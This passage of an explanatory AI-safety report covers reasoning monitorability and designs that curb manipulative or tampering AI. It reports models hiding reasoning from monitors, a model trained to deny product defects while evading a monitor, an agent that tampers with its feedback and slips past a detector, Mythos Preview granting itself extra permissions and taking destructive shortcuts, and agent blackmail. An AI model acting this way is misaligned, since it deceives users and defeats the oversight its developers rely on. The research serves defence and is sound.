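Redwood thinks there is about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar aims, and says OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. It adds that a model affected this way would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning when it took one. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad aims.

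Google's small run had a large effect, while OpenAI found none in several released models, most likely because Google's penalty targeted cheating, whereas OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but mostly ignored it. The share of episodes affected is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Redwood suggests measuring how much the reward changes when the grader can see the reasoning, relative to how much the reward varies overall. A developer who discloses an accident should report that figure too.

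### Pressure from outputs, old models and selection

A model's reasoning can also change when no scorer reads it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the final output. Training that makes the outputs look better can make the reasoning look better too. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hadida and colleagues in which training on outputs alone produced obscured reasoning that carried over to new tasks.

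This spillover is probably stronger when a model doesn't clearly separate thinking from answering. Mythos Preview's messages to users sometimes include text that resembles its private reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that training to improve those messages may also make the model's reasoning more user-friendly and less revealing. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into text than OpenAI's do, and that spillover is a bigger cause of this than the accidents.

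A model can also learn to write clean-looking reasoning by imitating earlier models, even if its own reward never depended on doing so. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training with transcripts of reasoning from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The first models in that chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts had also gone through filters that had access to the reasoning.

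A length penalty also makes reasoning harder to monitor, even though the scorer only counts tokens. OpenAI found that monitorability improves as models think for longer. Anwar and colleagues tested the reverse by training GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model, to reach correct answers with less reasoning. They scored the texts on two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text, and legibility is how easily a person can follow it. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 out of 4 to 3.48 over 200 training steps.

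A model can learn concealment from documents. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which GPT-OSS-120B was trained on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that read its reasoning and developers who would shut it down if they detected concealment. None of the documents contained an example of obscured reasoning, and no reward depended on the reasoning. After training, the model denied a real defect in 56% of its responses, up from 0.7%, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught only 40% of the denials. Leaving reasoning unscored doesn't stop a model from obscuring it if the training data explain how to avoid getting caught.

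Finally, developers put pressure on reasoning when they use monitor results to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 versions of a model, of which ten don't cheat, five cheat openly and five cheat without mentioning it. If they reject every version that the monitor flags, the share that cheats falls from a half to a third, but the monitor can't detect the five that still cheat. This resembles discarding stopped episodes, except that the developers discard whole models.

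Choosing between models based on what a monitor finds has a much weaker effect than training with a penalty. Picking one version out of 20 provides at most 4.3 bits of information, while a penalty can change the model after every batch of episodes. But developers often forget to count this choice as training. Korbak and colleagues warn that a similar effect can occur when developers use a monitor to find and repair faults in training tasks, because the cheats that survive from one training run to the next tend to be the ones the monitor missed.

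Even without this pressure, reasoning text may become less useful. OpenAI found in November 2026 that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can each increase a model's control over its reasoning. Better pretraining and some architecture changes also let models solve more problems without written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's own tests of unreleased models, several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

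### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability instead of only trying not to damage it. Their method rewards reasoning text for how much it reveals about the output that follows. Rewarding the reasoning directly seems to break the policy, but the method uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour.

The model answers each prompt several times, producing a reasoning text and an output each time. The training program then compares how probable an output is after its own reasoning with how probable it is on average after all the reasoning texts for that prompt. For a one-token output the reward is

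log [ π(o | x, z) / average of π(o | x, z′) ]

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output, z is the reasoning that came before it, and z′ stands for each of the sampled texts in turn. For longer outputs, the program divides the result by the number of tokens. On average, this reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other.

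For example, suppose a model samples four reasoning texts. Two plan an honest solution and two plan a cheat. Each plan gives a 90% probability to the matching output and 10% to the other, so the average for either output is 50%. A text that leads to the output it describes earns log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, whether the plan was honest or not. A text that promises honest work before a cheat earns log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. If the texts revealed nothing, each would give both outputs 50% and earn 0. (The example is an illustration added here.)

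This reward encourages a model to admit that it intends to cheat, whereas a penalty on bad thoughts discourages the admission. A model that writes down its intention to cheat and then cheats gets full marks for the reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues added two safeguards. The first caps the highest rewards for each prompt, so that training concentrates on the least informative texts. The second limits how far the probability of an output after a given text can differ from the original model's. Without this limit, the model could invent a private code in which a harmless sentence stands for a cheat, which would be perfectly informative to the model but useless to a monitor.

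They then tried to repair three damaged models:

| Cause of the damage | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for long reasoning | Monitorability score down from 3.79 to 3.48 | 56% of the loss recovered, with 80% of the savings in length kept |
| Training to evade a monitor | Monitor catches 1.4% of cheats | Monitor catches 37% of cheats |
| Documents about monitoring | Monitor catches 40% of false denials | Monitor catches 93% of false denials |

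The coding model's rate of cheating also fell, from 86% to 27%, and the other model's rate of false denials fell from 56% to 25%. Without the limit on private codes, the monitor caught 55% of the coding model's cheats but also flagged 20% of its legitimate solutions, compared with 4% under the full method.

The method also helped undamaged models. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a model's answer would be unsafe. With one small monitor, average accuracy on safe and unsafe answers rose from 61% to 70% on the benchmark HarmBench, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on the activations also improved. The drawback is that the reasoning became about twice as long on a set of ethical questions.

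These results refine the policy more than they contradict it. The reward depends on z, so it violates the strict condition R(x, z, o) = R(x, o). But the damage in Baker and colleagues' demonstration and in Google's run came from rewarding the absence of bad thoughts, which this method doesn't do. A more accurate rule would be that training must never reward reasoning for leading a monitor to a favourable verdict. Rewarding a monitor for being right isn't an obvious alternative, since Anwar and colleagues report that earlier attempts brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

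The method makes the reasoning informative about the output, but the reasoning may still not reveal a motive. A full draft of the cheating code in the reasoning predicts the output almost perfectly, even if the reasoning never mentions that the code cheats. A monitor that can interpret code would probably still detect the cheating, but a draft of a harmless-looking answer would give it no evidence of why the model wrote that answer. This is a serious gap for a counterfactual oracle, because a manipulative forecast may look like any other number.

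The experiments also used models that researchers had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues say they haven't tested further training or continued pressure to evade monitors. In the coding experiment, much of the improvement came from the model switching to reasoning that already led to correct code, and less came from the model honestly describing its remaining cheats. The switch is a welcome change in behaviour, but honest descriptions would be stronger evidence that the method exposes hidden reasoning.

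Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect monitorability, but they think developers might reasonably train on reasoning if this greatly improved a model's aims while reducing monitorability only slightly. For now, it seems sensible to keep the strict condition during ordinary training, run any training for monitorability as a separate stage, and save a copy of the model beforehand for comparison.

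### What a finding may change

Developers who never acted on what monitors find would have little reason to run them. The table sets out which responses are compatible with keeping the reasoning informative. (It is this report's own summary, and draws on Anthropic's practice and on the evidence above.)

| Response to a finding in the reasoning | Allowed? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Yes | The stop must not change the reward or decide which episodes enter training |
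| Start an investigation | Yes | Reading by itself changes no reward |
| Repair a scorer or training task | Yes | The repair must defeat the cheat whether or not the model mentions it |
| Add training tasks that penalise the misconduct | With care | Graders may look only at actions and outputs |
| Reject a finished model | Sparingly | Repeated rejection favours models that conceal |
| Remove flagged transcripts from training data | Only if the actions alone justify it | Otherwise the next model learns from reasoning that looks clean |
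| Lower the reward because of a flagged thought | No | The model can avoid the penalty by omitting the thought |

Repairing the task is usually the best response to cheating. If the reasoning shows that a model has written code to recognise its tests, the developers can add secret tests that such code fails. The cheat then receives no reward, even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. The developers should also check earlier outputs for the same cheat, because the monitor may have found only the cases that the reasoning described openly.

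Anthropic keeps its monitors separate from its training data. When a monitor or an audit reveals a problem, researchers build a small fixed test that reproduces it. They then develop a remedy against that test, using training data distinct from both the test and the monitors. They never train against the original monitors or adjust the remedy to satisfy them, so they can still use the monitors to check whether the remedy worked outside the test.

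The company used a similar approach when early versions of Mythos Preview gave themselves extra permissions and took destructive shortcuts. It added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and designed them to look unlike its safety tests. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so taking the same shortcut more secretly would have earned the model no reward. In some tasks, the misconduct had already happened when the model took over, and the company trained it to admit what had gone wrong.

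Fixing the cause of a problem takes time. Anthropic spent several months on a remedy for blackmail by its agents, and it has deliberately left some other problems alone, such as models reporting users to outsiders, because it hasn't analysed their causes well enough. A developer with a release date will be tempted to penalise the flagged thoughts instead, which would immediately improve the monitor's results.

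For a counterfactual oracle, the scorer should receive only the forecast, without any reasoning or explanation. If an auditor opens an old log and finds a plan to manipulate readers, the operators should stop using the oracle and find out what in its training made the plan worthwhile. They could then fix the leak or the scorer and retrain from a version that predates the plan. If they just penalised the plan and carried on, the oracle might still have it.

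Developers also need to check that the condition holds in practice, since Anthropic's error went unnoticed through three models. Redwood suggests that a person read 100 random samples of exactly what the scorer receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the samples will almost certainly include one that does. If 0.01% do, the chance is only 1%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 samples.

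Redwood's other suggestion works at that scale. A program rewrites the reasoning in stored episodes, changes nothing else, and runs the scorer again. If the rewards change by more than the scorer's ordinary variation, the reasoning is affecting them. This tests the condition R(x, z, o) = R(x, o) directly, much as planting random answers tests for a leak. The rewritten texts should include some blunt confessions of cheating or wanting power, because a scorer that ignores ordinary reasoning may still react to those.

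## Choose a design that allows inspection

Every safeguard described so far depends on keeping some text away from a person or a scorer, and one software mistake can undo it. Other designs let people read the answer, the reasoning and the activations whenever they like. Their safety depends instead on an assumption about a world model, a supervisor or a training process, which can be harder to check than access controls.

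### Erasing the answer only in a model

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. The copies share background causes, such as a supplier's late deliveries, but differ in whether anyone reads the answer. In the company example, the profit is 7.8 in the actual copy, where people read a forecast of 6, and 6 in the imagined copy, where nobody reads it. The reward depends only on the imagined copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing its actual readers.

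The problem is that nobody observes the imagined profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures occasionally make it real, while *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) has the AI compute it. A learning system uses past observations to model how the world changes. From this model, the AI builds a "planning world" in which the screen that should show its answer is always blank. It picks the answer that best predicts what happens there, then shows that answer to people on a real screen. Since nobody in the planning world sees the answer, the AI can't raise its score by choosing words that change the outcome.

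This design needs no hidden episodes, but its model has to predict what happens when people see a blank screen, and the data contain no such cases if people always see an answer. Holtman treats Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a form of exploration that would provide them. Past episodes in which people received the answer to an unrelated question are another source, because that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

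A wrong world model can do a lot of damage to the forecasts. Suppose the learning system has only seen published forecasts, and its model ignores their effect. After a forecast of 6 and a profit of 7.8, it expects 7.8 with a blank screen too. The oracle announces 7.8, the profit becomes 8.88, and the forecasts climb towards the self-fulfilling 10.5. Suppose instead that the model has learned the exact relation, 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast, but treats a blank screen as a forecast of 0. It then predicts 4.2. (Both calculations apply the earlier company formula to Holtman's design.)

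Even with these errors, the planner doesn't choose its answer for the effect on readers, so that part of the guarantee still holds. But Holtman warns that a model can be wrong in a way that makes the best action in the planning world cause harm in the real one as a side effect. For an oracle, that would be a text that scores well as a prediction but also hurts its readers. This seems unlikely if the answer is a single number, and less unlikely if it is a long explanation. The argument also covers only the planner. If the learning system is a network that scores better when the world becomes easier to predict, that network has the incentive that the design removed from the planner.

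Holtman applies the same idea to stop buttons. In the planning world, pressing the button doesn't stop the agent, so the agent has no direct reason to guard it. Operators could leave a monitor's interventions out of the planning world in the same way. An agent could still have indirect reasons to guard the button. One that makes paperclips might consider threatening people into helping, and its threats might work better if it blocked the button first.

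If the planning world represents objects and events in a recognisable form, inspectors can use it to see in advance how likely the AI's current plan is to end with the AI breaking into its own hardware. Holtman also suggests stopping the agent automatically when its expected score gets suspiciously high. Holtman argues that none of these measures can bring the risk to zero, so a powerful system needs several of them.

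### Rating an action the AI didn't take

When a supervisor rates an AI's actions, the AI can gain by interfering with the ratings, because ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action that inflates its own reward. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to break the link between an action and its own reward. At each step, the AI samples two actions independently from the same policy, meaning its current probabilities of choosing each action. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. Because the rating covers the action's long-term merits, the AI can be trained to maximise the next rating alone.

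Suppose, for illustration, that honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. The agent currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, work earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the action the agent carries out is instead sampled separately from the one the supervisor rates, the agent tampers in half of all steps whichever action is being rated. Ratings then average 1 + 5 = 6 for work and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering. Work rates 1 higher, as it would without any tampering.

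The general proof is short. Let k be the rated action, δ(k) its true rating and c the boost from tampering. The policy-gradient update is proportional to

(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)

where π(k) is the probability of choosing k, and ∇ stands for the direction of change in the network's parameters. The boost depends on the action taken and not on k, so its average contribution is 𝔼(c) × 𝔼(∇log π(k)). The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. On average, training therefore proceeds as if the ratings were honest.

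Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent's feedback passes through pairs of blocks, and the distance between two blocks encodes the number. An agent that pushes a block changes its own feedback. The results below are for the policy-gradient versions of the approval methods:

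| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with approval ratings and short-sighted training, and decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%. The agent whose rewards bypassed the blocks also moved them in 6% of episodes, even though it had nothing to gain, so the remaining tampering is probably accidental. With Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

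The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning fails in the same way.

The approval ratings in this experiment came from a network already trained on the true rewards, which is a better supervisor than most tasks will have. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise its own rating more than others. In the numerical example, if the boost of 10 applied only when the supervisor was rating tampering, an agent that tampered with probability p would get an average rating of 10p for tampering, compared with 1 for work. Training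 would still remove the habit if p were below 10%, but would strengthen it if p were higher.

This is a serious weakness for an AI that writes text, because reading an explanation can convince the supervisor that explanations in that style are excellent, which raises the style's ratings. If reading doesn't affect ratings in this way, people can inspect both the answer they use and the answer they rate at any time.

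An oracle's operators would also have to rate forecasts by judgement, before the outcome is known. Suppose they instead publish one forecast and score a second, unpublished one against the company's actual profit. The unpublished forecast can't affect the profit, but the published one does, and both come from the same network, so training pulls both towards 10.5. Rating by judgement avoids this, but it trains the oracle to make forecasts the supervisor thinks are good, and a supervisor who can judge profit forecasts well might not need an oracle.

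### Training that ignores consequences

Decoupled approval cancels tampering only on average, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how an average can hide manipulation. In its example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns its reward by winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. The chance that it gets the reward for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so by that measure it has influenced nothing. The paper calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment.

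Scientist AI, the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, aims for something similar in a system that only predicts. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Training pushes these probabilities towards those implied by a fixed dataset and fixed starting beliefs. An earlier step labels each record in the dataset either as a fact, such as a measurement, or as a communication act, such as "the minister said in March that growth would recover". The Predictor can then learn from what people said without learning to imitate them.

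The training has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on what the Predictor's published answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the result of a match correctly. He can forecast a defeat and then throw the match. Training does not reinforce this strategy if it never rewards a Predictor for being right about events it has influenced.

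Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement formally. Training must proceed in the same way if we swap futures that the starting beliefs treat as equally likely and leave the past unchanged. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction affects the direction. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues say that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a training process meets the requirement.

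Two of Bengio and colleagues' rules are easier to apply. The first is that developers may choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, only by measures computed from the fixed dataset. For example, if one checkpoint forecasts 6 for the company and another forecasts 10.5, the developers might test both in public on two identical companies and keep the more accurate one. Publication makes the forecast of 10.5 come true, so they would select a self-fulfilling predictor even though no training step rewarded one.

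The other rule allows observed consequences to enter only a later training run, as ordinary observations in a larger dataset. This could only slow the loop, because a successor that learns only from recorded profits inherits the effect of past forecasts. If the new dataset also contains those forecasts, the next Predictor could learn how publishing a forecast affects outcomes. Even then, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved, it may be impossible to separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the facts behind it using the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

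The table applies these rules to the data that monitoring produces, including some cases that Bengio and colleagues don't discuss:

| Monitoring data | Current training run | Later training run |
|---|---|---|
| A published forecast and what followed | No | Yes, recorded together |
| Forecast errors since deployment | No, not even to choose a checkpoint | As observations, never to rank Predictors |
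| An alarm from a monitor | No | As a record of the alarm, never as a penalty |
| Explanations the system wrote | No | As a record of what it wrote, never as fact |
| Accuracy on data fixed before training | Yes | Yes |

Inspectors who find a dangerous Predictor can still block its deployment. That decision happens outside training, where Bengio and colleagues allow explicit, audited criteria that include consequences. But if developers keep changing the training until a Predictor passes inspection, the inspection becomes a training signal.

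### The safety bound and its critics

The system around the Predictor includes a guardrail, which asks the Predictor whether releasing an answer would make a specified harm more likely than withholding it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives it a 55% chance and estimates that releasing this figure has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the system returns no prediction. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its deployment would raise the odds of the harm beyond a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. They prove that, at every step of training,

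chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define R_shell, imagine sorting randomly initialised Predictors into narrow bands by how badly they score on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were also a billion, the bound would rule out nothing. (These values are invented.)

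The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell and grows by no more than a factor of C_bad, so the product of the two limits the share in every band and therefore the average over all bands. It is harder to show that this product is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a low estimate of R_shell, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the estimate correct.

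Their case for a small R_shell is that the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users to cause the harm. If one Predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Predictors would make all 10,000. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure makes their case look much stronger than it is. Errors in a neural network often share a cause, and a Predictor with one general error, such as treating flattery as harmless, could make all 10,000 mistakes.

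For C_bad, they argue that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible but unproved. The result also depends on several further conditions:

- The guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor were perfectly honest.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs to steer the outcome.
- The harm doesn't come from honest mistakes or from people misusing a correct answer.
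- Only one Predictor is involved. Whether the guarantee holds when several interact is an open question.

Bengio and colleagues also specify what the labelling step must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online post, criticises the broader plan rather than this bound. It objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an AI agent. The guardrail is meant to withhold such an answer if it would raise the risk, so this objection is about how good the guardrail is. The post also argues that an AI that can't act will fall behind ones that can, and that nobody can learn what causes what from observation without further assumptions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's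 author answered that such a system would index human knowledge rather than do science. The point about causes matters most for a forecaster, which must somehow learn the effect of its own forecasts.

### Removing the choice of answer

The Scientist AI can take its own influence into account by looking for a forecast that stays correct after publication. In the company example, the only such forecast is 10.5. The startup founder example has three, 10%, 80% and 90%, and in such cases Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to written rules outside the Predictor. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of forecasts instead.

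The procedure starts with the outcome that would follow if the oracle gave no answer. It then adds the outcome that would follow if the oracle announced that first outcome, and keeps adding the outcome of every answer a reader could pick out of the set so far. The final set is the smallest one that no reader can make false by narrowing it down and acting on the result. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this smallest set exists.

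If the oracle has to report an interval, that interval runs from the no-answer outcome to the value that repeated announcements approach, provided two conditions hold. Higher forecasts must never lead to lower outcomes, with no sudden jumps, and announcing a range must never cause a reaction outside those that its individual values would cause. For the company, the sequence 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53, ... rises towards 10.5, so the oracle reports "between 6 and 10.5", where 6 is the counterfactual oracle's forecast and 10.5 is the self-fulfilling one.

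In the founder's case, Heitzig assumes a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set covers 10% to about 26%, with scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, because repeated announcements starting from 40% move down to 10%. A second rule, which includes every self-fulfilling value, gives 10% to 90%. The oracle has no discretion under either rule, but the person who picks the rule does. That choice matters because a founder might well close the company after one answer and carry on after the other.

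People can read these answers freely, since Heitzig aims to remove the oracle's choice but not its influence. The weak point is the network that predicts how people would react. In the founder's case, 80% is a tipping point. If the interval conditions held, a no-answer estimate of 79% would produce an interval from 10% to 79%, while an estimate of 81% would produce one from 81% to 90%. A small error, or a small bias that training had rewarded, could therefore change the whole message. Heitzig's remedy is to grade the network only on accuracy and let no learning signal pass back through the choice of set. It is still unclear how to check the predicted reactions to all the answers the oracle never gives.

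### Comparing the options

The table sets these designs beside three ways of inspecting a counterfactual oracle from earlier sections.

| Option | What may be inspected | When | What must hold | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure only in a model | Everything, including the planning world | Any time | The model correctly predicts a world where nobody reads the answer | Forecasts drift, or the learning system gains from influence |
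| Decoupled approval | Everything | Any time | Reading shifts all ratings equally, and the supervisor judges well | An answer raises the ratings of answers like itself |
| Scientist AI | Everything | Any time | No consequence of deployment affects the current run, and dangerous Predictors are rare | Developers select models by their live results |
| Set-valued oracle | Everything | Any time | People fix the rule in advance, and the network predicts reactions accurately | A biased prediction moves the whole set |
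| Reading after scoring | Answers, logs and activations | Once the reward is final and no related question is pending | The oracle is myopic and the seal holds | Someone opens a log early |
| Monitor inside the seal | The hidden run, by a fixed program | Live | Nobody outside can tell that an alarm went off | A faulty monitor goes unnoticed for months |
| Inspection only in read episodes | Everything in those episodes | After the oracle has shut down | The oracle can't tell the episodes apart, and no reward or training follows | People never see how an answer affects the scorer |

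The three options for a counterfactual oracle need no new theory, and an operator can combine them. The four other designs allow much more inspection, but the only evidence for them so far is proofs under strong assumptions and, for decoupled approval, experiments in simulated worlds.

### An economic forecaster that must keep its logs

Suppose a finance ministry wants an AI to forecast quarterly economic growth. The law requires the ministry to keep every log for two years and to show any of them to an auditor on request. Businesses read the forecasts and adjust their hiring and investment.

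A counterfactual oracle would be a poor choice here because growth has only four quarterly figures a year to score forecasts against. If the draw erased one forecast in a hundred, the oracle would get one scored answer every 25 years on average, and erasing half of them would still give only two a year. Adding forecasts of employment and tax receipts wouldn't help much, because these move with growth and would have to share its draw. The auditor would also spoil one of the few scored episodes by reading a sealed log before the growth figure is out.

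Decoupled approval doesn't suit the task either, since economists would have to rate the forecasts in advance and the AI would learn to agree with them. The most practical option is to train an ordinary forecasting model under the Scientist AI's rules, without relying on its safety bound:

1. Close the dataset on a fixed date, and record every past forecast together with the growth that followed.
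2. Choose the checkpoint using years set aside before training, preferably from before the ministry published any AI forecasts.
3. Freeze the model and use it for a year.
4. Let monitors, staff and the auditor read anything at any time.
5. Train a new model on a date set in advance, however well the old one did.

A frozen model receives no reward while it is in use, so nothing a reader does can change its reward. But freezing a model doesn't make it safe if its earlier training was flawed. Everitt and colleagues point out in their paper on safety frameworks that a frozen system still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. A model that had learned to steer its readers would continue to do so. The ministry should therefore not start from a chatbot trained on human approval or a forecaster tuned on its live accuracy.

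The ministry also has to decide what to publish. Suppose growth would be 1.0% without a forecast, and 0.9% plus a quarter of the forecast with one. Publishing 1.0% would produce growth of 1.15%. Only a forecast of 1.2% would stay correct once published, and Heitzig's interval runs from 1.0% to 1.2%. That range is probably narrower than the ordinary error in a growth forecast, so the ministry could reasonably publish 1.2% with its usual margin. Forecasting whether a particular bank will fail is different, because a calm forecast and an alarming one might each come true if published. For that question, the ministry should publish a range produced by a rule fixed in advance, or decline to answer.

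If the auditor reads the logs and finds a plan to influence readers, the ministry can withdraw the model that day and look for the cause in its training. But the ministry can no longer switch to whichever model forecast best last year. After a shock such as a pandemic, it would have to rely on its own economists until the next training run.
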